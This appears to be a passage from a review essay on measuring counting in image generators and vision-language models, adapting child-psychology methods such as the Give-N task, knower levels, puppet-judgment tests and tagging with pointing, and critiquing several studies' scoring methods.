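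A stricter rule also considers when the child gives a number by mistake. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, took this rule from research on children and applied it to AI models. To know the number n, a subject must:

- give n objects at least 67 percent of the time when asked for n, and
- give n objects no more than half as often when asked for other numbers.

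The limit on wrong uses matters because a child who always grabs two toys is right every time the experimenter asks for two. The example below gives an invented child's answers to three requests for each number from one to six.

| Number | Objects given when asked for it | Correct | Times the child gave this number on the 15 other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 67% | 0 |
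| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 67% | 6 (40%) |
| 4 | 3, 3, 5 | 0% | 1 (7%) |
| 5 | 3, 6, 3 | 0% | 1 (7%) |
| 6 | 3, 8, 7 | 0% | 1 (7%) |

The child easily passes for one and two. The child gave three objects on two of the three requests for three (67 percent), but also on 40 percent of the other requests. The limit is half of 67 percent, or about 33 percent, so the child is a two-knower. The rule in *Early number word learning* would have classified the child as a three-knower. The stricter result seems fairer here, since this child apparently gives three objects for almost any number word above "two".

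The result also depends on the list of requests. Suppose the tester had also asked for seven, eight, nine and ten, and the child had answered with large handfuls. The same six mistakes would be spread over 27 requests for other numbers instead of 15, so the error rate would fall from 40 to 22 percent and the child would pass on "three". A tester who uses a long list should check each neighbouring number separately as well as the average.

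Three trials per number are also very few. A subject that gives the right number half the time has a 50 percent chance of getting at least two out of three right. With 50 trials per number, its chance of reaching 67 percent correct is below 1 percent. A three-year-old won't sit through 50 requests for each number, but an image generator can easily produce 50 pictures for each.

### The order in which children learn the words

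*Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (Rane, Ku and colleagues, 2024) summarises how children move through the levels. Most become one-knowers by the age of two and a half to three. Wynn found that two-and-a-half-year-olds gave one object when asked for "one". For larger numbers, they gave several objects but not the correct number. Children learn "two" months later, then "three" and, in some studies, "four". They then learn the remaining numbers together, because they have worked out that adding one object leads to the next number word. An experimenter can therefore stop at five or six.

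Children who know only the first few number words still know something about the others. Condry and Spelke (2008), whose work Rane and colleagues review, studied three-year-olds who could recite to ten but could not give more than two objects. When shown eight objects, these children did not know that "eight" was a better label than "four", but once an adult told them there were eight, they knew that "four" was wrong. They also knew that eight is more than two, but not that it is more than four.

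Producing a set of a given size is harder than saying how many objects are in one. A child asked how many lemons are on the table can count them and repeat the last word without knowing that it stands for the total. To hand over five lemons, the child has to remember the request, count out lemons and stop at five. Many children who can count to five cannot do this. Guessing also succeeds less often, since a child who picks a number at random from one to ten will be right a tenth of the time, compared with half the time when choosing between two pictures.

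An image generator faces a further difficulty that has little to do with number. The child picks up ready-made ducks, but the generator has to draw each one, keep it separate from the others and fit them all into the frame, so a wrong total can come from bad drawing.

### Whether the task underrates children

Some children can do more with number words than their knower level suggests. *Introducing Mr. Three* reports that some children who are not yet three-knowers can learn to pick out sets of "three", at least in some circumstances. Context also matters. Rane and colleagues describe a 26-month-old who gave one treat to each of his dogs but could not, or would not, give one dried pea to each of his toy trains.

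The underestimate seems modest, though. After the training in *Introducing Mr. Three*, 129 children took the Give-N task again, and only eight were three-knowers or above. The levels of 87 children stayed the same, while 18 rose and 24 fell. If the first test had simply underestimated what the children knew, practice should have moved more of them up than down. A third of the children changed level, which is about what researchers see when they repeat the task without any training, so the changes reflect a problem of reliability. A single child's measured level may therefore be too high or too low, and the task probably misses some partial knowledge of larger number words.

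### Three sizes of one image generator

Rane and colleagues adapted Give-N to test three versions of Parti, a Google image generator, with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They took 40 food and animal words that most children learn before age three and asked for 1 to 15 of each item, with prompts such as "seven apples". Human raters counted the objects in the pictures.

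They also wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in one adjective. The common version might ask for "four yellow bananas" or "three fluffy dogs", and the uncommon one for "four blue bananas" or "three spiky dogs". Another set specified a medium, as in "a painting of five dogs". The table shows the correlation between the requested number and the number in the picture.

| Prompts | 350 million | 3 billion | 20 billion |
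|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Common adjective | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Uncommon adjective | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Different media | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Performance improved greatly from the smallest model to the middle one, but hardly at all from the middle one to the largest. Uncommon adjectives lowered the correlation for all three models, although for the largest the difference was significant on only one of two measures. A system with numerical abstraction should draw four bananas when asked for four, whatever their colour. But with only five pairs of prompts, it's hard to say how general the effect is, and spiky dogs may just be harder to draw as separate, recognisable animals.

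All three models also became more accurate at "nine", after doing badly at seven and eight. Rane and colleagues noticed that many of the pictures for "nine" showed a 3 × 3 grid, and that grids seemed more common there than for any other number. They did not measure this, but suggest that the training data may contain many such grids with matching captions. If so, a model could be right about nine because it has learned a familiar layout. The limit on wrong uses can help check this, because a model that has linked the word to the number should rarely draw nine objects when asked for eight or ten.

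The correlations measure whether larger requests tend to produce more objects, which is useful to know, but they don't give a knower level. A generator that always drew twice as many objects as requested would have a correlation of 1 without ever drawing the right number. A generator that drew one to four objects correctly and five for every request from 5 to 15 would be a four-knower, yet its correlation would be only 0.74.

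Rane and colleagues look at accuracy for each number. The largest model was fairly reliable up to four, better than the others at five and six, and poor from seven on. They conclude that the models lack the step by which children extend what they know to all larger numbers. The accuracy pattern supports that conclusion much better than the correlations do.

### A six-knower that no child resembles

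Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) tested both naming and production in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*. For naming, they showed VLMs pictures of up to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects. For production, they asked image generators for one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. They published a first version in 2024, and the 2025 journal version includes newer models. All of the systems are old by now, but the results are still useful as a case study in assigning knower levels to machines.

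| System | Task | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | naming | 74%, six-knower | 74%, four-knower |
| Gemini Pro | naming | 71%, six-knower | 60%, four-knower |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | naming | – | 89%, four-knower |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | naming | – | 82%, four-knower |
| LLaVA 1.6 | naming | – | 37%, two-knower |
| DALL-E 3 | production | 48%, four-knower | 32%, one-knower |
| DALL-E 2 | production | 39%, three-knower | 34%, two-knower |
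| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | production | 33%, two-knower | 28%, one-knower |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | production | – | 41%, three-knower |
| FLUX | production | – | 44%, two-knower |

GPT-4V and Gemini were classified as six-knowers. No child stops at this level, because children go from knowing at most four number words to mastering counting. The two models got further than a four-knower without the general rule that takes a child past four. Their classification also came from naming the number of objects in pictures, whereas children are classified by producing sets of a given number.

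The journal version classifies both models as four-knowers. Testolin and colleagues do not explain the change, and GPT-4V's accuracy was the same as before. The reworded limit on wrong uses requires a model to give n less than 50 percent of the time when the right number is a different one. Applied to the same averages, this is more lenient than the old wording (it would make the invented child above a three-knower), so it cannot have lowered GPT-4V by two levels. A ceiling on the scale could have done so. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 89 percent of the time overall, so even if it made no mistakes up to four, it must have averaged at least 80 percent on five to ten items. Either it did unusually badly at five, or the scale stopped at four, the highest level in the article's scoring rule.

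DALL-E 3 fell from four-knower to one-knower, and its accuracy dropped by a third. Testolin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had reduced the computing power behind the service. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 also lost five percentage points and one knower level, even though anyone can download its weights, so the model should not have changed. Some of the decline probably comes from a change in method. Two of the researchers checked the images by hand in 2024, while an object detector counted the objects in 2025.

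The results also depend on which pictures are discarded. For the 2024 version, the researchers replaced ambiguous pictures and all those with more than 20 objects. They argue that this could not penalise a model, because they applied the criteria without regard to the requested number. But it could inflate a model's score, because no request went above ten and so every picture with more than 20 objects was a mistake. When asked for eight, nine or ten dots, Stable Diffusion drew more than 30 most of the time, and none of those failures lowered its score.

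Some errors again involve familiar shapes. DALL-E 2 and FLUX sometimes arranged dots in the shape of the requested digit, so a request for 8 dots produced a figure eight made of the wrong number of dots. Two older VLMs, ViLT and BLIP-2, tended to answer 4 or 6 regardless of the picture, which Testolin and colleagues attribute to common spatial layouts in the training data.

### Do the errors follow Weber's law?

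In the 2024 version, Testolin and colleagues also tested for the proportional errors that Weber's law predicts. For each model and kind of object, they fitted a straight line:

log(spread of the answers) = α + β × log(average answer)

Under Weber's law, the slope β is 1. For the independent counting slips described earlier, it is about 0.5.

DALL-E 3 came closest to Weber's law, with slopes of 0.98 for apples, 1.10 for people, 0.85 for butterflies and 0.98 for dots. GPT-4V's slopes did not differ significantly from 1 for people, butterflies and clip-art, but its slope for dots was 0.73. Gemini's results fitted a line poorly for every kind of object except people, for which the slope was 0.62. Stable Diffusion followed the law for apples and butterflies but not for people or dots.

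This evidence is weak. Each line was fitted to at most ten points, so a slope as high as 1.23 was still counted as consistent with 1. Removing pictures with more than 20 objects also narrows the spread at the top of the range, which tends to lower the slope. Unlike human adults, DALL-E 3 made mistakes even with sets of one to four objects.

The journal version compares each model's pattern of answers with that of an ideal human who makes no errors up to four and estimates larger numbers with a w of 0.15. The correlation was 0.93 for Gemini and 0.89 for the larger Qwen model, although Qwen was far more accurate. The ideal human makes mistakes from five upwards, so a model that counted perfectly would match the pattern less well than one that made the same mistakes.

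### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a production test spread on Chinese social media in which users ask an AI to draw 13 eggs. In *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* (2026), a Shangyou News reporter tried it on the chatbot Doubao and got 12 neatly arranged eggs. The reporter then asked for 14. Doubao replied that it would add an egg to the previous picture, and produced 13. Requests for 14 roses and 14 basketballs also failed, as did attempts with two other chatbots, Yuanbao and Qianwen. *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that a user tried nine image models and found that four drew 13 eggs correctly the first time.

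Doubao produced a picture of 13 eggs when asked for 14 but not when asked for 13, which shows why a test needs more than one request. Asking only for 14 would have shown an error, while scoring only how often pictures of 13 eggs appeared would have counted the same picture as a success.

One explanation for the errors is that eggs come in standard boxes. Li's (2026) report for China National Radio, *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜*, lists boxes of 12, 16 and 30 as common, and 12, 15 and 16 as typical wrong answers. Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, adds that 13 is a prime number, so 13 eggs cannot form a full rectangle with several rows. If egg boxes cause the errors, models should do better with 13 cats, or with eggs scattered on a table. If rectangles cause them, cats should be as difficult as eggs, and 11 and 17 should be harder than 12 and 16. The failures with basketballs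 suggest that boxes don't explain all the errors, but one reporter's trials are not conclusive.

Wang also says that mainstream models get 30 to 50 percent of requests for more than ten similar objects right on the first try. He attributes the figure to public industry tests without naming them.

### What controlled tests of newer generators show

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, ran a much more careful test on five open image generators. These generators gradually turn random noise into a picture, so a tester can reuse the same noise and change only the number in the prompt. For 3,088 of the pictures, two people who did not know the prompts counted the objects, and a third decided when they disagreed.

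Besides exact accuracy, Yue and Vance measured what they call order. They compared pairs of pictures made from the same noise and calculated how often the request for the larger number produced more objects, excluding pairs with equal counts. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 means it did so no more often than chance.

| Generator | Order, requests for 2–8 | Order, requests for 12–25 | Exactly right, requests for 12–30 |
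|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| SD3.5-M | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

All five models followed the requested number for small sets. For larger sets, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still followed it roughly, while SD3.5-M drew a median of between 4.5 and 8.5 objects regardless of the number requested. Exact accuracy does not show this difference. A simulated estimator that loosely followed the request had an order of 0.72 to 0.80 but was exactly right only 5 to 7 percent of the time, about as rarely as SD3.5-M.

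Yue and Vance then tested whether SD3.5-M could draw large sets. They placed a blurred grid with the right number of objects in the starting noise, and people found the requested number in 59 percent of the resulting pictures, compared with 4 percent when the number was only in the prompt. So the model can draw that many objects but lacks a link from the number word to the quantity. Describing the grid in words, as in "three rows of four", barely helped, which casts doubt on the advice in the Chinese reports to specify rows of eggs. When the grid and the prompt gave different numbers, SD3.5-M and two other generators usually drew the number in the grid. A familiar layout that forms early in the drawing process might also override the number word, but Yue and Vance did not test layouts that a model had produced itself.

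Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, test more broadly but measure less precisely. They tested nine systems, five of them commercial, on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Their score measures how close the number drawn is to the number requested, with 1 for a perfect match, and it cannot provide a knower level. Every system got worse as the number rose. Among prompts that specified an arrangement, grids scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for random placement and 0.31 for scenes. Yue and Vance show that such a measure can mislead, since for requests above ten, always drawing 16 objects gives a smaller average error than their looser simulated estimator does. NumBench also weights each object by the detectors' confidence, so even a correct picture may score well below 1.

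Neither study shows how well the best commercial generators perform now. Yue and Vance tested only open models, and the commercial pictures in NumBench date from January 2025 to July 2026. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3.

### What a knower level means for a model

A child's knower level can be used to infer which other numbers the child understands. A three-knower also knows "one" and "two", and a child who can give five or six objects can usually give larger numbers within their counting range. Both inferences depend on the order in which children learn numbers, and a model may not have learned them in that order.

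Parti's rise in accuracy at "nine" suggests that a model could pass at one to four, fail at five to eight and pass again at nine. Calling such a model a nine-knower because nine is the highest number it passes would be misleading. It would be more accurate to list the numbers the model passes and show how often each request led to each result, separately for every kind of object. The requests should include numbers with a familiar layout, such as 9, 12 and 16, and their neighbours.

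Success at small numbers also doesn't reliably predict success at larger ones. Across pairs of requests for two to eight objects, Qwen-Image drew more objects for the larger request 99 percent of the time. When asked for 12 to 30, it drew the exact number in only 21 percent of pictures. A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce 20 objects therefore has to ask for 20, even if the model passes at six. Even children who pass Give-N have gaps in their knowledge of counting, so producing the right totals is not enough to call a model a "cardinal-principle knower."

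Comparisons with a child's age have the same weakness. Rane and colleagues liken Parti to children of about three or four, and the accuracy scores look similar. But a four-knower of that age is usually on the way to mastering larger numbers, while a generator's level gives no reason to expect that its next version will master them. "Reliable up to four with apples and dogs, in 50 pictures per request" is a better description because it doesn't imply that the generator will progress as a child would.

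## Checking each step of a count

In the Give-N task, a child who hands over seven ducks when asked for eight may have said a number without moving a duck, skipped a number, or stopped one number too early. All three mistakes produce the same wrong answer, so psychologists also test the counting principles one at a time. A study from October 2026 does the same with VLMs by having them mark the objects they count.

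### Judging a puppet

In 1983, Rochel Gelman and Elizabeth Meck asked children aged three to five to watch a puppet count and say whether it was right or wrong. *The Role of Knowledge of Counting Principles in Acquiring Counting Skill* (Çakır, 2013) describes three such tasks, which tested the one-to-one principle, stable order and the cardinal principle, and a fourth in which the children did the counting. The children recognised the puppet's mistakes with most set sizes but could not count the larger sets properly themselves.

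*Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) reports that even three-year-olds rejected a puppet's counts when it skipped objects, counted objects twice, used a wrong sequence of number words or gave a wrong total, with sets of up to 20. They also accepted correct counts done in an unusual way. These unusual counts are an important control because a child who knew only the usual routine would reject them along with the mistakes.

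A child could still catch a wrong total by comparing it with the last word of the count, which adults often stress ("one, two, three, FOUR"). Psychologists call this a last-word rule. Gelman and Meck controlled for it with trick trials. The puppet counted a row correctly and gave the total, then counted the same row from the other end, made a hidden mistake and gave a different total. Each total matched the last word of its own count, so a child using only the last-word rule would have had no reason to object. Three-year-olds still concluded that the puppet had made a mistake. In a 1986 study by Gelman's group, 70 percent of three-year-olds knew that two counts of the same set should agree.

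Children did less well in a study by Briars and Siegler (1984). Three-year-olds accepted unusual correct counts more often than wrong ones, but often accepted wrong ones too. Four-year-olds and some five-year-olds rejected nearly all the wrong counts, but also rejected unusual correct ones. Gelman and Meck replied that Briars and Siegler had made the children count first, which may have made them stricter about unusual counts. That could explain the older children's answers, but not why the three-year-olds accepted so many wrong counts.

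Çakır's own experiment helps show what children listen for. He showed 21 English schoolchildren, aged four and a half to six and a half, videos of a boy counting five bricks in English and in Turkish, which the children did not know. The table lists how many children called each count good.

| What the boy did | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Counted correctly | 17 | 15 |
| Used one word twice but ended on "five" | 13 | 10 |
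| Used one word twice and ended on "four" | 0 | 8 |
| Ended on "six" | 0 | 16 |
| Skipped a brick | 5 | 4 |

In English, most of the children accepted a repeated word if the count ended on the right number, but none did if it ended on the wrong one. They seem to have judged these counts mainly by the last word. They couldn't judge the Turkish counts this way, yet most still noticed when the boy skipped a brick. So they understood something about matching words to objects that did not depend on a memorised list. Çakır takes the results as support for innate counting principles, but children of this age could have learned the principles from years of practice.

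In newer versions of the test, children also explain their judgments. In *The Relationship Between Confidence and Conformity in a Non-routine Counting Task*, children watched cartoon girls count rows of 7 to 12 items, said whether each count was right or wrong, and then explained why. One girl split the Spanish word for "seven" across two objects, which breaks the one-to-one principle but keeps the familiar sound of the list. Without the explanation, a tester cannot tell whether a child rejected this count because of the split word or because something else looked odd.

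### What pointing does

Preschoolers count most accurately when they point at or touch the objects. Pointing could help them remember which objects they have already counted, or say exactly one number word per object. Alibali and DiRusso (1999), in *The function of gesture in learning to count*, separated these two possible effects by having 20 preschoolers count chips without gesturing, while gesturing themselves, or aloud while a puppet pointed for them.

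The children counted better when either they or the puppet pointed, but they tended to lose track of which chips they had counted when they pointed themselves, and to have trouble matching the number words to the chips when the puppet pointed. Alibali and DiRusso conclude that a child's own pointing helps with both tasks. The study is small, but its design shows why a tester should record the kind of error as well as the score, since two children with the same number of wrong totals may need help with different steps.

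Graham's *The role of gesture in children's learning to count* combined pointing with the puppet test. Eighty-five children aged two to four counted sets of two, four and six objects. They also judged a puppet's counting when its pointing matched its number words, when it did not match, and when the puppet did not point. The match between the children's own words and gestures varied systematically with age.

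### Principles before skill, or skill before principles

These experiments are part of a long dispute. Gelman and Gallistel argued that children are born with non-verbal counting principles and use them to understand the number words they hear. Their opponents think children first learn counting as a routine and work out its principles later.

Some children's mistakes suggest that they are following principles. Le Corre and colleagues mention children who count "one, three, four, six", always in that order, and others who count with the alphabet. Nobody taught them to do this, so they may have been looking for an ordered list to count with. But the first group may have just memorised the number words badly, and counting with the alphabet is rare. Gelman and her colleagues also argue that the demands of tasks such as Give-N hide what children know. In 1993 she tried an easier task, asking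 children "What's on this card?" and helping them to count. Of the two-and-a-half-year-olds, 60 percent met her criterion for sets of up to five, but only 30 percent did so for larger sets.

Much of the opposing evidence comes from Wynn's studies with the Give-N task, in which children spent about a year knowing only the first few number words. When asked to fix a wrong set, some children changed the count instead. They counted three objects as "1, 2, 5", which made the last word match the number requested.

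Children can also count a set in different orders without understanding that the order doesn't affect the total. In *The Relationship between the Order-Irrelevance Principle and Counting Skill*, a significant number of preschoolers could recount a set in a new order, giving "one" to a different item, but did not predict that the total would be the same.

Le Corre and colleagues tried to settle the argument by giving the same children both Give-N and a very easy puppet task. An experimenter asked a Kermit puppet to put six, seven or eight toy elephants into a covered bin. The puppet counted aloud correctly, but stopped at five when asked for six and went on to nine when asked for eight. The child only had to answer a question such as "Is that six?"

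| Level on Give-N | Children | Correct answers about the puppet |
|---|---|---|
| One- and two-knowers | 12 | 53% |
| Three- and four-knowers | 12 | 52% |
| Cardinal-principle knowers | 13 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. All the children could recite to ten, and the groups' average ages were within three months of each other, so neither vocabulary nor age explains the gap. A child could have passed using only a last-word rule, which makes the failures more informative. Six of the 24 children in the lower groups answered their first three questions correctly, compared with about three expected from guessing, so Give-N may underrate a few of them.

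The study also explains part of the earlier disagreement. The three-year-olds in the age range Gelman had tested averaged 63 percent, which is better than chance. This group included both children who understood the cardinal principle and children who were guessing, so someone who looked only at age would have wrongly concluded that three-year-olds partly understand it.

These results make it unlikely that most children fail Give-N just because it is demanding, but they do not rule out every innate principle. In *One-to-one correspondence without language*, Koopman, Arre and colleagues (2019) found that baboons were better at choosing between two amounts of food when the layout highlighted the one-to-one relation between them. Part of one-to-one correspondence therefore seems not to need words. But Gelman and Gallistel also claimed that innate principles guide children's learning of the number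 words. If that were true, children should not take about a year to discover what counting is for.

Children may not all develop these abilities in the same order. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a study of 75 children aged four to eight in which those who counted better also tended to do better on order irrelevance and error detection. But for almost any two abilities, an individual child could be good at either one without being good at the other.

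### Giving a model a finger

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine VLMs on 682 images. Of these, 302 were dot pictures with 1 to 200 dots, 200 were photographs with 8 to 80 objects, and 180 were photographs with 2 to 10. Four of the models saw only a selection. In the tagging condition, each model worked through the following loop:

1. The model receives a picture and a request to count, for example, the apples.
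2. It outputs the coordinates of one or more apples.
3. The software draws a dot at each point with a number beside it, and returns the marked picture.
4. A message asks whether every tag is on a different apple, whether any apple has no tag, and whether two tags share one.
5. The model adds tags or gives its total. It can use up to six tool calls before it has to answer.

The software draws a tag wherever the model puts one, even on an empty table. It can't recognise objects itself, so any mistake in finding or tracking them is the model's. In some conditions the model could also zoom in, grey out counted objects or lay a grid over the picture, much as a child leans in or pushes counted crackers aside.

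Jia and colleagues knew the position of every object in the dot pictures and the crowded photographs. Their program pairs tags with objects so that the total distance is as small as possible, with at most one tag per object. It does not allow pairs further apart than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects, or 15 pixels if that is larger. It then sorts the tags and objects into four classes:

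- **On-target:** a tag that the program has paired with an object.
- **Duplicate:** an unpaired tag close to an object that already has one.
- **Phantom:** an unpaired tag with no object nearby.
- **Omission:** an object without a tag.

The classes make it possible to split a wrong answer into parts. If N is the true number of objects, then:

number of tags = N − omissions + duplicates + phantoms

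answer − N = (answer − number of tags) + (duplicates + phantoms − omissions)

The first bracket is zero if the model follows the cardinal principle and gives the number of tags as its total. The second contains the error from failures of one-to-one correspondence.

In a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on-target, missed one apple and answered 24. The first bracket is 24 − 24 = 0 and the second is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The cardinal principle therefore holds, one-to-one correspondence fails, and the entire error comes from the missed apple. If the model had placed one tag on each of the 25 apples and then answered 24, its accuracy score would have been the same, but the error would have come from the last step, stating the total.

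The classes can also show that a correct answer came from a faulty count. When Gemini 3.1 Pro counted a photograph of 46 logs, it placed 46 tags and answered 46, but only 44 of the tags were on-target. The other two, a duplicate and a phantom, offset two logs that had no tag. The same model had answered 32 when asked for a direct answer.

In sparse pictures, a tag can count as "on-target" without being on a dot. The dots in the main set have a radius of 14 pixels, but the median allowed distance was 44. On the near-regular dot arrays, GPT-5 mini's on-target tags were a median of 40 pixels from the centre of their dots, so most were beside a dot. For models like this, the number of on-target tags depends on the distance chosen. Grok 4.5 had 53 per 100 objects under the standard rule, 36 when Jia and colleagues cut the distance by a quarter, and 73 when they raised it by half. For Gemini 3.7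 Flash, the figure stayed between 82 and 89. The classes are reliable for models that point precisely and much less so for the rest.

### How far the models count exactly

To compare the models' ranges, Jia and colleagues use a measure called R80, the largest set size up to which a model's exact accuracy stays at 80 percent or more. They first fit a curve that can stay level or fall, but not rise, as sets grow. Suppose a model is always right up to four dots, then right on 9 of 12 pictures with five dots, 11 of 12 with six and 6 of 12 with seven. Because accuracy rises from five to six, the fit pools those two sizes and assigns both 20 of 24, or 83 percent. R80 is then 6, although the model scored only 75 percent at five.

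The R80 values below come from direct answers to the dot pictures. The other columns give errors per 100 objects in the tagging condition, across the dot pictures and the crowded photographs.

| Model | R80 (95% interval) | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Answer equals number of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 15 | 1 | 13 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 22 | 1 | 22 | 89% |
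| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 78 | 8 | 55 | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 31 | 30 | 86 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 28 | 4 | 21 | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 79 | 2 | 32 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 47 | 11 | 45 | 95% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 47 | 10 | 100 | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 69 | 3 | 53 | 93% |

The lower end of the range from 3 to 150 dots is uncertain because Grok 4.20, like the other three models with a reduced set, was tested on only four dot pictures of each size. With so few pictures, a single mistake lowers a model's score at that size to 75 percent, which is below the threshold. Grok 4.20's interval extends to 20 dots, so it may not be worse than Claude Sonnet 5.

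A model can clearly do well at one part of counting and badly at another. Claude Sonnet 5 was fairly reliable up to about 20 dots without tags, but left 78 of every 100 objects untagged when it had to point. The problem may be in turning a location into coordinates, so this result does not show that the model cannot count. Grok 4.20 usually gave the number of its tags as the total, although it had missed most of the objects, much like a child who applies a last-word rule to an incorrect count.

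"Direct" also needs a qualification. The prompt asked for a single number, but several of the models first generated hidden reasoning, which is text that a model produces before its answer and the user does not see. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 tokens of it, rising to 3,146 for pictures with 150 dots. The Qwen models generated none. A model with an R80 of 150 could therefore have counted the dots row by row in its hidden text rather than taking them in at a glance.

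As a control, Jia and colleagues repeated the direct test with reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting. Flash-Lite's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its R80 fell from 7 to 4. GPT-5 mini lost 9 percentage points of accuracy, and its R80 fell from 7 to 2. The control did not work for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because its reasoning could not be switched off and at the lowest setting it still generated a median of 500 tokens. Its R80 of 120 in that test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do without reasoning.

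### Do the answers come from the tags?

On the crowded photographs, the number of tags matched the model's own direct answer in only 10 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model. We would expect more matches if the models estimated the total first and then scattered that many tags over the picture without using them to count.

In a stronger test, the software secretly removed one on-target tag after the model's first round of tagging, renumbered the others and returned the altered picture. A model that ignored its tags would still give the number it had originally placed. Gemini 3.7 Flash restored the missing tag or started over in 84 percent of runs, Flash-Lite did so in 57 percent, and GPT-5 mini in only a third. The two Gemini models' answers matched the number of tags visible at the end in 84 and 87 percent of runs, respectively. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the visible number in nearly every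 run but seldom restored the tag or started over, which suggests that it accepted the count without checking it.

The repairs are better evidence than the matching totals. After each round, the software's message listed the numbers of the new tags, so a model could have taken its total from the text without using the picture. To put a tag back on the right object, the model had to detect that the object had no tag.

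Jia and colleagues conclude that for models that can point, the trace of tags is the computation. That seems too strong. In another of their tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash could place only one tag at a time. It stopped early and left 68 of every 100 dots untagged, yet its totals were right for 85 percent of the pictures. Those totals must have come from something other than the tags, perhaps from hidden reasoning. The tags also don't show how a model counts when it answers directly, because tagging is a different procedure.

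### Counting from the other end

Jia and colleagues also tested order irrelevance. They told four models to tag the dots in the same 68 pictures in reading order, from top left to bottom right, and then in the reverse order. Models can give different answers to identical requests, so a total might change for reasons unrelated to order. The researchers ran each order twice to measure this variation.

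The reverse order is also unusual and may simply be harder. As a second control, they rotated the pictures by 180 degrees and asked for normal reading order. This reverses the original sequence of the dots without requiring the model to scan backwards.

| Model | Same total, same order twice | Same total, opposite orders | Same total, picture rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% | 87% |
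| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% | 30% |

Flash-Lite's answers agreed 44 percent of the time when the order was reversed, but only 65 percent of the time in the repeat control, where nothing changed. Reversing the order therefore accounts for about 22 percentage points of disagreement. Part of that came from difficulty, since accuracy fell from 60 to 47 percent in the reverse order. With rotated pictures, accuracy was 63 percent and the effect of order shrank to about 10 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 18. Order probably still has some effect, but a much smaller one than it appears to have without the repeat control.

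Gemini 3.7 Flash passes, but this result adds little information beyond its accuracy, because a model that is right more than 90 percent of the time in either direction cannot often give different answers in the two directions.

The test also differs from the one for children, in which psychologists ask a child to predict the total of a count from the other end, or to judge a puppet whose two counts disagree. A child may skip a duck on the way back and still know that the totals should match. Jia and colleagues compared the totals that the models produced, which measures whether the procedure is stable but not whether a model predicts that the totals will match. A test closer to the children's could show a model two tagged copies of a picture with different totals and ask whether both counts can be right.

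### Errors exposed and errors prevented

Tagging did little to improve the counts. Across nine models and three sets of images, it reliably raised accuracy over direct answers in two of 27 comparisons and reliably lowered it in four. Seeing the tags did not help much either. When five of the models listed coordinates without seeing any marks, they did at least as well as with tags in 11 of 15 comparisons.

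Tagging also records where a count went wrong. In crowded photographs, Flash-Lite skipped 38 of every 100 objects and double-counted only about 4. Children who know how to count also lose their place more often than they count something twice. Flash-Lite rarely checked its work, placing a second round of tags in only 17 percent of runs even though the software had just asked whether anything was missing. In a smaller set of images, removing that question raised its accuracy from 40 to 46 percent. The question seems to have prompted the model to guess again. It reported more objects than it had tagged in 13 percent of runs with the question and 6 percent without it. With the question, those higher totals were right only 17 percent of the time.

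Children count tidy rows more accurately than scattered objects, and Flash-Lite did the same when it used tags. It was right on 90 percent of regular arrays and 71 percent of clustered ones, whereas its direct answers were more accurate on the clustered arrays. With tags, it kept its advantage on grids with gaps and on hexagonal patterns, so it was not just multiplying rows by columns. Qwen3-VL-8B lost the advantage on those patterns, so its resemblance to children did not extend to them.

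Jia and colleagues describe such parallels as qualitative. They did not give children the same pictures or fit the models' errors to children's. Children also improve with practice, while these models carried nothing over from one picture to the next. And a child can feel where their finger is, but a model has to give a location as numbers. In a pilot that used pixel coordinates, Flash-Lite answered on its usual scale of 0 to 1,000, so every tag landed in the wrong place, and the model sent the same wrong points four times. Anyone using the method should first check that a model can hit a single dot, or a mismatch of units will look like a failure to count.

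The study cannot test stable order because the software numbers the tags itself. To test it, the software could place correct, unnumbered marks one at a time while the model supplies the number words, much as a puppet pointed for the children in Alibali and DiRusso's experiment. A model that counts well this way but badly with its own tags would have a problem finding or tracking objects, while one that still makes mistakes would have a problem with the number words.

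## Testing whether number survives rearrangement

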